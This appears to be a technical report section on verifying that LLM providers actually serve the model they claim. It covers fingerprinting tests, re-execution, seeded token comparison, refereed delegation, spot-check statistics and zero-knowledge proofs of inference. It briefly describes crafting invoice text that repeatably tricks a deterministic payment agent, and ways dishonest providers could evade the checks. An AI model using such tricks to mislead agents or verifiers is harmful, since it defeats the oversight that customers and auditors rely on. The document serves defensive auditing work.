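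Deterministic output reduces the number of runs needed to test each prompt. If a model with random sampling gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. With a deterministic model, one run shows the response, but only for that seed and exact prompt. The model may still give the harmful answer with another seed or prompt.

Determinism guarantees the same output only for the same input, so two inputs that look alike to a person can still lead to different outputs. The bank's agent would be deterministic even if it drafted the right payment every time an invoice contained "Please pay by 3 May" and the wrong one every time it contained "Payment is due on 3 May". Ten thousand correct drafts in testing would not rule this out, because the next supplier may use a phrase that nobody tried.

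Cooper and colleagues found a case of this sensitivity by accident. The standard prompt format for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the outputs differed between runs that otherwise agreed completely, although the date was irrelevant to the maths and science questions. The figure counts any change in the text, so many final answers may have stayed the same, but a guarantee of identical output can stop applying when only the date in the input changes.

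Repeatability can help an attacker. Someone who finds invoice text that tricks a deterministic agent can expect it to work again whenever the rest of the input is the same, and can refine it beforehand on a copy of the system. With random sampling, the same attack might sometimes fail.

A deterministic model can be consistently wrong, as with the medical chatbot's lethal dose. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned the same meaningless token would satisfy their definition.

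## Checking a provider by running the model again

The bank in the payment example wants to know whether the approved model wrote each draft. If the bank has the model's weights, it can rerun requests to look for model substitution, where a provider charges for one model and serves a cheaper one. The substitute may be a smaller model, or a quantised copy of the approved model, with its weights rounded to fewer bits.

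Substitution seems to happen, at least among resellers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of the services failed a fingerprint test. One service sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Providers can also serve faulty output by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to some English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks.

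### What the text alone gives away

A customer who has only the replies can try to recognise the model from its writing. This distinguishes unrelated models fairly well, but it doesn't reliably detect a quantised copy. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers on replies from four models and their 8-bit copies. The classifiers were correct about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Benchmarks hardly helped either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. A customer might reasonably accept such a copy, but the contract should then allow it.

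Mixing replies from the real model and the 8-bit copy makes detection even harder. Cai and colleagues tried a statistical test that compares a batch of the provider's replies with a batch from the real model. When one in five of the provider's replies came from the 8-bit copy, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three statistical tests reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B, even without mixing.

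Newer tests are much better at detecting that a provider has substituted a different model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model often repeats a particular wrong answer that other models don't give. The test records the official service's answers and counts how often a reseller's answers differ. Across 16 commercial models, it caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a cheaper price tier, with no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. It also flagged 7 of 28 real reseller services. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. However, the test needs the official service as a reference, so it can't expose cheating by the company that runs that service. A reseller that recognised the questions could also evade the test by forwarding them to the real model.

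*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that uses the model's weights but needs only text from the provider. The auditor runs the claimed model over each reply and measures how surprising the reply's tokens are compared with the model's normal output. After adjusting for the batch's overall temperature, the auditor counts the replies that are more than three standard deviations above the expected surprise.

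When another model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. But in one setting, the test never detected that a tenth of the replies came from the previous release of the same model. It also counts 8-bit serving as honest, so a customer who has paid for 16-bit weights needs a test that can distinguish the two.

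### Exact re-execution

A verifier with the weights can feed in the prompt and the finished reply together and get the scores for every position in one pass, instead of generating the reply again token by token. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of this method at three to five times that of generation.

The simplest test is whether the verifier's result exactly equals the provider's. Alves and colleagues built EigenAI's re-execution service on this test. The test works only if everything that affects the arithmetic is the same on both sides. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature 0 to several commercial services running Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and no reply exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model.

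A match on a short reply is also weak evidence, because a slightly altered model usually picks the same tokens. Karvonen and colleagues often saw more than 95% of tokens agree when they changed a minor setting. If the provider supplies the model's scores for each token, comparing those as well as the tokens would reveal more.

### Fingerprints of the intermediate results

Most providers can't promise bit-identical arithmetic, so several methods allow for rounding differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the numbers a model calculates on the way from tokens to scores. Storing them all would take too much space, so the provider records only the 128 largest activations in the last layer, with their positions, once every 32 tokens and compresses each record to 258 bytes. The method uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them least.

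The verifier recalculates the activations and compares them with the record. A computer stores each activation as an exponent for its scale and a mantissa for its digits. The verifier rejects the reply if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects the reply if the mantissas of the remaining values have a mean difference above 10 units or a median difference above 8.

Ong and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma-2-9B on different chips and with different attention software. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, compared with at least 67 with a hidden instruction to praise tacos and at least 125 when another model had produced the record. Their thresholds gave no false alarms or misses, but they chose them after analysing these same measurements, so new data could produce some errors. In preliminary experiments, 8-bit and 16-bit inference differed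 only slightly, and they expect the method to separate the two reliably only when the provider and the checker use the same hardware and attention software.

A provider can also evade the check by writing the reply with a cheap model and then running the right model over the finished text once to get genuine fingerprints. This costs less than generating the reply with the right model. The fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated the text.

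### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of words directly. Their method, Token-DiFR, relies on a common way of sampling that gives the same probabilities as laying them out on a line. The software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier that knows the seed can work out which token should have won. When the provider's token *b* differs from the verifier's token *a*, the verifier calculates

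*δ* = (*z*ₐ + *T g*ₐ) − (*z*_b + *T g*_b)

where *z* is a token's score in the verifier's own run, *T* is the temperature and *g* is the random number. If the totals are 24.56 and 24.50, the gap is 0.06 and rounding could easily explain it. A gap of 4 is much harder to explain. If the tokens match, *δ* is 0. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages *δ* over many tokens and compares the average with those of honest runs.

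Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows how well the method separated honest from altered runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. The figures cover only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Tokens checked | Weights cut to 4 bits | Stored attention data cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
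|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The honest runs in the table came from two types of chip, and the differences between the chips' results hid the small change in temperature. When provider and verifier used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Karvonen and colleagues left out honest runs of this model with another serving program, because those runs differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit change did. A provider that honestly used that program could therefore fail the test.

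A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needs no shared seed. It detects 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens and sends 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it cannot show who chose the words.

At temperature 0 the verifier doesn't need a seed, so anyone with an open model's weights can test its providers. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five services offering Llama-3.1-8B. Two gave results consistent with the precision they advertised, and three diverged more. Two of those three were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their divergence. A high divergence score therefore shows that something differs from the reference, but not what. A dishonest provider could also pass this test by running the right model only for requests at temperature 0.

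### A learned check

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that doesn't require the customer to run the large model. A platform that has the weights trains several small networks in advance. For each prompt, the provider passes the model's last-layer activations through one of these networks and returns the result, a list of about 1,000 numbers. The customer uses another small network to turn this list into a prediction, and calculates the correct answer from the prompt and a secret that the provider doesn't know. The reply passes if the distance between the two is below a threshold.

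The platform sets the threshold so that about 95% of honest replies pass. For five models with 13 to 70 billion weights, the test wrongly flagged 3.0% to 4.4% of honest replies and missed fewer than 3% of substitutions. The substitutes had at most about 7 billion weights, though, so these figures don't show whether the test would detect a quantised copy.

The secret is essential because without it, Sun and colleagues could forge a passing list 99.9% of the time without running any language model. Even with it, a provider that collects several hundred prompts under one secret can train a smaller model to imitate the right answers, so the platform has to keep changing the secret. The list also depends only on the prompt, so a provider could run the right model on the prompt and use a cheaper one to write the reply.

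### Letting two providers settle a dispute

If the bank can't run the model itself, it can give the same job to two providers. When their answers differ, somebody has to decide who is right. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapt a method called refereed delegation, in which the referee does very little computing and can be the customer. They describe it mainly for training, but it works for inference too:

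1. Each provider sends hashes of its intermediate results. A hash is a short value that changes if the data changes. The referee looks for the first step, such as the calculation of one token, where the hashes differ.
2. For that step, each provider sends a hash for every operation, covering its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
3. If they disagree about which operation belongs there or what its inputs are, the referee can settle it from the model's description and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee recalculates that one operation.

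The last step takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If one provider is honest, the referee always accepts that provider's answer. If both give the same wrong answer, no dispute arises, and if they give different wrong answers, the referee exposes one and accepts the other. The bank should therefore avoid two providers that could collude or that rent machines in the same data centre.

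The method also needs reproducible arithmetic. Without it, two honest providers would end up in a dispute because their results differed. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes different chips perform operations in the same order. With it, Llama-3.1-8B took 98% longer to run on an A100, and the method already requires paying two providers. The library handles only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, while large commercial models usually run at lower precision on several GPUs. The newer methods for getting identical results across chips and GPU layouts could ease these limits.

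### How many replies to check

Checking every reply is expensive, so a verifier would normally check a random sample. Let *f* be the chance that one check exposes cheating. A single check then misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching the provider at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose the bank's vendor sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. If the test recognises every substituted reply, *f* is 0.1 and 29 checks give a 95% chance of catching the vendor. *IMMACULATE* (2026) considers a much weaker test that recognises only 1% of such replies. Then *f* = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the number of checks needed is

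*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many requests the vendor handles, so for a large service the cost per request is tiny. But spot checks are much less likely to catch rare cheating. If the vendor changes the payee on one payment in 100,000, 3,000 checks have only a 3% chance of including that payment. Spot checks work against a vendor that cheats on many requests to save money, but the bank needs some other protection against a single forged draft.

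The formula holds only if the provider can't tell which replies the bank will check until it is too late to change them. Otherwise it can use the right model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. The provider should therefore commit to its record of requests, replies, seeds and any fingerprints before the bank draws its sample. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) use this order to check bills in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*. The provider commits to its evidence in each receipt before settlement, and can wait for an audit before producing a proof. The bank also has to compare the recorded replies with those it received, and count a missing record as a failure.

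The checks must be independent as well. To save work, some systems randomly choose which parts to examine once, then use that choice for several requests. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that this makes the results dependent, so checking thirty requests this way may provide less evidence than thirty separate checks. The sample also has to cover all the traffic. If the bank checks only daytime requests, it will never catch a vendor that switches models at night.

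Finally, the formula treats one failed check as proof of cheating, which is wrong if the test can give false alarms. If a test flags 3% of honest replies, an honest vendor has a 60% chance of failing at least one of 30 checks. The bank should instead limit the share of checks a vendor can fail. Sun and colleagues calculate that if a test makes each kind of error less than 5% of the time, 30 independent checks are enough to bring both error rates in the final verdict below 1 in 100,000.

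### Who could hold the weights

The main objection to all these methods is that customers of closed models can't use them. Song points out that these customers don't have the weights or the seed, and don't see the full context, which may include a hidden system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their methods can't check closed models from outside, although a provider can use them to monitor its own servers. Refereed delegation doesn't help either if only one company has the model.

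An auditor or regulator could run this check for customers, who don't have the weights. The provider would give it the weights in confidence, or let it work on a machine inside the provider's building, and the auditor would rerun a sample of real requests and publish the failure rate. The methods allow this, but the auditor would need suitable chips, and strong security because thieves could target its copy of the weights. It would also need to see customers' prompts, which for the bank include invoices and account numbers. And it would have to compare the provider's records with replies that customers had kept, because the provider could otherwise show it replies that pass the check but were never sent to anyone.

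Customers would then rely on the auditor's competence and independence instead of the provider's word. A customer who doesn't want to trust either the auditor or the provider needs a proof they can check without the weights.

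## How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

A provider can prove that a reply came from the model it committed to without revealing the weights. It publishes a commitment to the weights, rewrites the network in exact whole-number arithmetic, expresses each layer as equations, and proves that the equations hold for this prompt and reply. The customer then checks the proof instead of repeating the calculation. Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it, as with matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's arithmetic.

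### Checking a product without redoing it

Let *A* be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Anna, the prover from the water test, says that their product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Ben doesn't want to multiply the matrices himself, so he picks a random vector *r*, say (3, 5), and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*:

- *Br* = (5·3 + 6·5, 7·3 + 8·5) = (45, 61)
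- *A*(*Br*) = (1·45 + 2·61, 3·45 + 4·61) = (167, 379)
- *Cr* = (19·3 + 22·5, 43·3 + 50·5) = (167, 379)

The results agree, as they always do when *C* is right. If Anna had written 51 instead of 50, *Cr* would be (167, 384), and Ben would reject her answer.

A false *C* can still pass by chance. With 51 in place of 50, the two results differ by (0, *r*₂), so *C* passes only if *r*₂ is 0. If Ben draws each number from *q* possible values, any false product passes with probability at most 1/*q*. That is 1 in 101 if he uses the numbers from 0 to 100, and less than 1 in 2 billion with the range that Solberg's system uses for its basic arithmetic.

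Ben's check saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in the usual way takes *n*³ multiplications, while the check takes 3*n*². For *n* = 5,120, the width of Qwen2.5-32B, the usual way takes about 134 billion multiplications and the check takes about 79 million.

Anna must commit to *C* before she learns *r*. If she knew that Ben would pick (3, 5), she could send the false second row (48, 47), because 48·3 + 47·5 also equals 379. Every method in this section depends on the prover fixing its answer before it learns the random number.

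*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) reduces the whole comparison to one equation by using powers of a single random number *z*. With *z* = 10, the entries of *C* combine to 19 + 22·10 + 43·100 + 50·1,000 = 54,539. Applying the same powers of *z* to the columns of *A* and the rows of *B* gives (1 + 300)(5 + 60) + (2 + 400)(7 + 80), which is also 54,539.

### Committing to the weights

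Ben had both matrices, but a customer has neither, because *B* contains the provider's weights and *A* contains intermediate results. The provider therefore has to commit to the weights first. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls a commitment binding if nobody can feasibly match it with two different sets of weights, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the weights.

Many systems build commitments from hashes. The provider cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, which it publishes. To show later that a block belongs to the commitment, the provider reveals the block and the neighbouring hash at each level, which comes to ten hashes for 1,024 blocks.

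An inference proof also has to establish the values of weighted sums over all the weights. Solberg first encodes each column of weights by treating them as the coefficients of a polynomial and storing its values at twice as many points as the column has weights. The encodings of two different columns therefore differ at more than half of the points. His verifier checks 153 random places in the encoding, which would almost certainly reveal a mismatch if the prover had used other weights.

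### An integer model

A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer at every step. In ordinary floating-point inference, the answer depends on the kernel and the batch, so most proof systems use an integer model. Solberg's model stores each weight as a whole number from −127 to 127 with a shared scale. At a scale of 1/128, a weight of 0.4 becomes 51.

Multiplying and adding whole numbers gives large totals, which the model has to scale down and round. The proof has to cover the rounding too. Suppose the total is 21 and the scale is 8. The result 2.625 rounds to 3. The prover supplies the rounded number *c*, and the equations require that

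0 ≤ 21 + 4 − 8*c* < 8

For *c* = 3 the middle part is 1, which passes. For *c* = 2 it is 9 and for *c* = 4 it is −7, which both fail. Only the correct value passes, so the verifier can check it without dividing.

The proof is then about the integer model, so the provider has to serve that model to customers. In Solberg's system, the proved statement doesn't involve the original checkpoint, so the proof doesn't show how closely the integer model matches it. Song points out that the integer model and the ordinary one diverge over long texts and wherever two tokens nearly tie, so even an honest provider that serves the ordinary model and proves the integer one can't prove some of its replies. Customers who notice which replies lack a proof also learn something about the hidden calculation.

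Song's FlashProve-Next tolerates small rounding differences. It recalculates randomly chosen pieces of the computation, each from the inputs the server recorded for that piece, so rounding errors from earlier layers can't build up in the comparison.

In addition to its weights, an integer model contains scales, rounding rules and tables, all of which Solberg fixes with a second published hash. Like the commitment, this hash must not come from the server, which could otherwise choose the tables and change the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

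### Arithmetic that wraps around

The equations use a finite field, a set of numbers where arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. In the field with modulus 101, the numbers run from 0 to 100, so 60 + 50 = 9. Every number except 0 has an inverse. For example, 8 × 38 = 304, which leaves 1 when divided by 101, so dividing by 8 means multiplying by 38. Cryptographers use fields because a polynomial of degree *d* that isn't zero everywhere has at most *d* zeros in a field. Two different polynomials of low degree therefore rarely agree, so the verifier can compare them at one random point.

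Wrapping around also lets a dishonest prover cheat in new ways. In the field with modulus 101, the rounding equation above accepts *c* = 41, because 8 × 41 = 328 leaves 25 when divided by 101, and 21 + 4 − 25 is 0. The prover could then produce a valid proof that 21 divided by 8 rounds to 41. To prevent this, the equations must also limit *c*, for example to numbers from 0 to 11. With that limit, no wrapped value falls between 0 and 7, so 3 is again the only answer.

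zkGPT (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was built to prove GPT-2's inference while keeping the weights private. Like other earlier systems, it uses a modulus so large that intermediate totals never reach it. Rounding steps still need limits, and arithmetic with such large numbers is slow. Solberg uses the modulus 2,130,706,433, which fits in 32 bits. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about a quarter of this, so he must prove for every equation that neither side can pass the modulus.

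A single missing limit can let the system accept a false proof. One step of normalisation multiplies a sum of squares by a power of two to bring it into a fixed range. But 130,050 × 16,384 exceeds the modulus by 32,767, so the proof treats the product as 32,767. That lies in the allowed range, so a prover could have used a scale that was far from correct for that sum. Solberg added a limit, and the verifier then rejected a forged proof. It accepted the same forgery once he removed the limit from both programs. Another forgery of this kind changed every token that a small test model generated.

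Tests with honest replies are therefore not enough for an evaluator, because they would all pass even if the limit were missing. Solberg argues mathematically that each equation holds in the field exactly when it holds for ordinary whole numbers, and that each step has only one acceptable output. A vendor with its own proof system should be able to produce the same two arguments.

### The sumcheck protocol

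Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products. The sumcheck protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that such a sum is right without the verifier adding it up. Take the entry 50 in Anna's matrix, which is 3·6 + 4·8. Call the two terms *k* = 0 and *k* = 1. The line 3 + *k* passes through the two numbers from *A*, and the line 6 + 2*k* through the two from *B*. The entry is therefore *g*(0) + *g*(1), where

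*g*(*k*) = (3 + *k*)(6 + 2*k*) = 18 + 12*k* + 2*k*²

Anna sends the coefficients 18, 12 and 2. Ben checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 18 + 32 = 50. Then he picks a random value for *k*, say 10, where Anna's polynomial gives 338. The two lines give 13 and 26 at that point, and 13 × 26 is 338, so he accepts.

If Anna wanted to claim 51, she would need another polynomial, because the true one adds up to 50. She might send 18 + 13*k* + 2*k*², which adds up to 51 but gives 348 at *k* = 10, where the lines still give 338. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so she has at most two chances in *q* of escaping detection.

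For a longer sum, the prover labels each term with *n* bits, which is enough for 2ⁿ terms. The claim is

*H* = Σ *g*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ), added over all *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ in {0, 1}

where *g* is a polynomial that also has values between and beyond the bits. The protocol removes one variable per round:

1. The prover adds up over every variable except *x*₁ and sends the result, a polynomial *g*₁(*x*₁).
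2. The verifier checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *H*. It then picks a random number *t*₁ and works out *g*₁(*t*₁).
3. This value becomes the new claim, about a sum with *x*₁ fixed at *t*₁ and only half as many terms. The two parties repeat the steps for *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on.

After *n* rounds, the claim about the sum has been reduced to a claim about the single value *g*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ). If no variable has a power higher than *d*, a false sum goes undetected with probability at most *nd*/*q*. A sum of 5,120 products needs 13 rounds. Solberg draws the random numbers from an enlarged field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, so a false sum of this length goes undetected with probability below 2⁻¹¹⁹.

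The same method can check an entire matrix at once. The verifier picks a random row position *i* and column position *j*, which need not be whole numbers of rows or columns in the original table. Just as the line 3 + *k* continued past the entries 3 and 4, each matrix extends to a polynomial that has a value at every position. The prover then runs one sumcheck on

*C*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *A*(*i*, *k*) *B*(*k*, *j*)

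If a single entry of *C* is wrong, the extended version of *C* is wrong at nearly every position, so checking one random position will almost certainly reveal the error.

### From the reply back to the prompt

Ben's check ended with two numbers, 13 from *A* and 26 from *B*. In a real proof, the verifier can't calculate either number. The 26 depends on the weights, so the prover opens it against the commitment. *VRMaaS* (2026), which applies such proofs to models that score other models' replies, explains that the verifier has to confirm both that the value belongs to the committed weights and that the computation proof used the same value. Without the second check, a provider could prove a calculation that used a cheaper model's weights while presenting a commitment to the advertised weights.

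The 13 depends on the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. It therefore becomes a claim about that output, and another sumcheck reduces it to claims about the previous layer's weights and input. The proof repeats this step through all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, from the reply back to the prompt, both of which the customer has. The only remaining claim is about the table that turns tokens into numbers, and the commitment also covers that table.

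Solberg's prover goes through the model twice. It first works forward, calculating each layer and committing to the intermediate results that the equations need, then works backward to prove the claims. As in re-execution, one pass covers the prompt and the finished reply together.

The verifier checks short polynomials, compares a few values at random points and tests the openings against the published commitment, all without multiplying by the model's weights.

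*NanoZK*, by a different Wang (2026), gives each layer its own proof and links the layers with hashes. For example, the proof for layer 5 contains a commitment to that layer's output, the proof for layer 6 contains a commitment to its input, and the verifier checks that the two agree. Different machines can then prove different layers at the same time. An auditor with little time could check only some layers, but a provider that guessed which ones could cheat on the others. NanoZK's full guarantee requires checking every layer.

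### Lookup tables

A network also needs operations other than sums and products. Softmax, which the first section described as turning token scores into probabilities, also sets how strongly each token is influenced by earlier ones, and it uses exponentials. Normalisation uses a square root. Activation functions, which transform the numbers between two multiplications, follow smooth curves. For these steps, proof systems mostly use a fixed table of permitted input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

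For softmax, the table might list 1,024 × e^(−gap), where the gap is how far a score falls below the highest score. The scores 2, 1 and 0 have gaps of 0, 1 and 2, and the table gives 1,024, 377 and 139. Dividing each by the total of 1,540 gives 66%, 24% and 9%, in line with the results of the exact formula. The proof again checks the division as a multiplication plus a limited remainder.

The table also stops a prover from understating the highest score. If the prover claimed a highest score of 1, the token with score 2 would have a gap of −1, and Solberg's table has no negative gaps. The prover must separately show that the claimed maximum is one of the scores, which prevents overstatement.

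NanoZK uses tables with 65,536 entries for softmax, activation functions and the inverse square root in normalisation. The other Wang's 2025 system avoids a table for the square root. For example, the squares of 2, 4, 6 and 8 average 30. Wang's rule adds 1 for stability, giving 31, and the prover supplies 5 as the root. The equations check that 5² ≤ 31 < 6², which confirms that 5 is the largest whole number whose square is at most 31.

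A large proof may contain hundreds of billions of lookups, and the verifier can't go through them one by one. A method called LogUp turns them into fractions. Suppose the prover looked up 3, 3 and 7 in a table that contains 3, 5 and 7. It reports that it used the entries 2, 0 and 1 times, and the verifier tests at a random *Z* whether

1/(*Z* − 3) + 1/(*Z* − 3) + 1/(*Z* − 7) = 2/(*Z* − 3) + 0/(*Z* − 5) + 1/(*Z* − 7)

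If the prover had looked up 4, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* − 4), and no counts on the right could match it. Another series of sumchecks adds up the fractions for the verifier. When the table contains pairs, the prover first uses a random factor to combine each pair into one number.

Wrapping could also hide false values here. If a prover looked up the same false value exactly as many times as the modulus, that value's fractions would add up to zero. Solberg's proof for a text of 16,384 tokens makes about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times his modulus, so he divides the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, about half the modulus, and counts each group separately.

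### Replacing the verifier's random numbers

In the sumcheck as described, the verifier has to answer every message with a new random number, and one proof may need about a million of these numbers. Nobody else would have reason to believe the result, because the prover and verifier could have agreed on the numbers in advance. The Fiat–Shamir method removes this exchange by having the prover calculate each random number itself, as a hash of everything it has sent so far.

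Anna could use it for her matrix by hashing *A*, *B* and *C* and taking *r* from the result. If she then changes *C* to suit *r*, the hash changes and so does *r*. Ben or anybody else can calculate the same hash later.

However, Anna can now try different false values of *C* in private until the hash produces an *r* that lets one pass. If each attempt has a 1 in 2 billion chance of passing, she would need about 35 minutes at a million attempts a second. A cheat's chance of success is roughly the number of attempts times the error probability of one attempt, so non-interactive proofs need a much smaller error probability. At Solberg's error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³, a cheat who made 2⁶⁰ attempts would have about one chance in 9 trillion.

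The hash has to cover everything the random numbers are supposed to test. If it left out the commitment to the weights, a provider could see the random numbers before choosing the weights. Solberg's record therefore begins with the whole statement, including the commitment and the hashes that fix the text. The method also assumes that the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers. Cryptographers widely rely on this assumption but haven't proved it for any real hash function.

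Anthropic calls the proofs its FlashProve system produces zkSNARKs, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". "Succinct" means the proof is short and quick to check compared with the computation. "Argument" means soundness holds against cheating provers with realistic computing power. "Of knowledge" means the prover must have the weights, not just show that suitable weights exist.

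### Hiding the weights

This kind of proof can be sound and still reveal the weights. In the sumcheck example, Anna sent 18 + 12*k* + 2*k*², from which Ben could calculate that the two products were 18 and 32. If he already knew the numbers 3 and 4 from *A*, he could work out the weights 6 and 8.

The prover can hide its polynomial by adding a random one. Before the check, Anna commits to the random polynomial 7 + 5*k* + 4*k*², which adds up to 23 over *k* = 0 and 1, and announces this total. Ben picks a random multiplier, say 2. Anna proves that her original polynomial plus twice the random one, 32 + 22*k* + 10*k*², adds up to 50 + 2·23 = 96. Ben can check this total, but the random part hides the original coefficients. Anna can't adjust the random polynomial to cover an error because she has already committed to it.

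The values at the end of the sumcheck must also be hidden, because each is a weighted sum of secret weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes proofs of training, the prover never sends the row of numbers that the check ends on. It commits to the row and proves that the row gives the right result.

An unprotected commitment can reveal weights to someone who guesses them. If a provider published the plain hash of a single 8-bit weight, anyone could hash every possible value and see which one matched. A whole row is harder to guess, but *zkLLMPoT* warns that an auditor who suspected that a row had particular values could confirm it the same way. To prevent this, the provider can mix a secret random number, called a blinder, into the commitment, so that every possible row is consistent with the published value.

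Openings also leak information about the model. Each of Solberg's proofs reveals 153 random groups of four numbers from every encoded column, and half of the encoded numbers are enough to reconstruct the column, so about 19,000 proofs would give away the whole model. A provider can add random numbers to each column before encoding it, but this protection may eventually fail as proofs reveal more of the encoding. Solberg reports that FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. Song's design avoids the limit by opening the weights inside the proof, where the verifier can't see them.

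Zero knowledge hides information from the person who checks the proof, not from the provider. The bank's vendor still has to read every invoice to run the model on it. But NanoZK can replace the prompt with a commitment, so the bank could let an outside auditor check the vendor's proofs without sharing the invoices or their account numbers. Most systems leave the model's architecture public, including the number and size of its layers, though Song tries to hide that too.

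### The statement proved

The first section wrote a single run as *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), for weights *W*, prompt *x*, seed *r* and reply *y*. With *c* for the published commitment and *b* for the blinder, the proof establishes that the provider knows a secret *W* and *b* such that

*c* = Commit(*W*, *b*) and *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

In words, the committed weights, this input and this sampling rule produce this output. *F* is the complete integer model, including its tables, rounding and rule for picking tokens.

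The statement has to include the sampling rule because a provider could otherwise pick any token with a non-zero probability. Solberg's customer sends a fresh random number with the request, and the seed is a hash of this number, the commitment, the prompt and the settings, so the provider can't choose a convenient seed. The proof then shows that each token is the one the seed selects. In the softmax example, a random number of 0.70 points to position 1,078 out of 1,540, which falls in the second token's segment. At temperature 0, the proof shows instead that no other token had a higher score. A provider could still refuse to answer until the customer sends a number it likes, so customers should count refusals.

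Solberg's statement also requires the reply to end at the first stop token or, if there is none, at the agreed maximum length. Without this rule, a provider could save money by cutting a reply short, and the shortened reply would still be valid.

Other systems prove less of the computation. The statement proved in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) covers the computation from the numbers that enter the first layer to those that leave the last, but not the earlier step that converts tokens to numbers. If the bank used such a proof without checking that step itself, the vendor could run the calculation correctly on a different invoice and still produce a valid proof.

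The bank's identity claim also covers the system prompt. In Solberg's design, the customer must see the full text the model received, and the verifier rejects a proof if the beginning of that text is hidden. Song lets the provider commit to a hidden system prompt together with the weights. The customer then knows that the prompt hasn't changed, but not what it contains.

Like any claim about a single run, the statement does not establish whether the reply is true or safe. A provider can prove a run that produced a wrong payment draft as easily as one that produced a correct draft. The formula also does not specify when or where the run took place. Song notes that his proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which chip carried it out.

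### Tying the proof to an evaluation

The commitment *c* is only a number, and the formula doesn't connect it to any tested model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) explains that a valid proof ties the output to the committed weights, not to an outside reference model. If the bank approved the agent after a month of trials, the vendor could then commit to a cheaper model and attach a valid proof to every reply.

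If the provider publishes the checkpoint, anyone can close this gap by converting the checkpoint with the published program, calculating the commitment and comparing it with *c*. They can also run any evaluation they like on the same weights. In Solberg's system, recalculating the commitment also lets them check that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, which his soundness argument assumes. If the weights are secret, the provider would have to prove this once per model. A mismatch isn't always a sign of fraud, because Solberg's conversion program uses floating-point arithmetic and other hardware may occasionally round a weight differently. It is therefore safer to publish the converted integer model as well.

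For closed models, the evaluation has to refer to the commitment. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, a trusted registrar receives the weights before the first request, checks their format and size limits, and publishes the commitment. An evaluator could do the same and test the model at that point. The evaluation report would then include the commitment *c*, and the bank would accept only proofs that use it.

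*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a version in which the provider never hands over the weights. In its example, an insurance company commits to a private model, passes an audit tied to that commitment, and later proves that each customer's result came from the committed model. An evaluator with only ordinary access could similarly link its test results to the committed model by requiring a proof with every answer.

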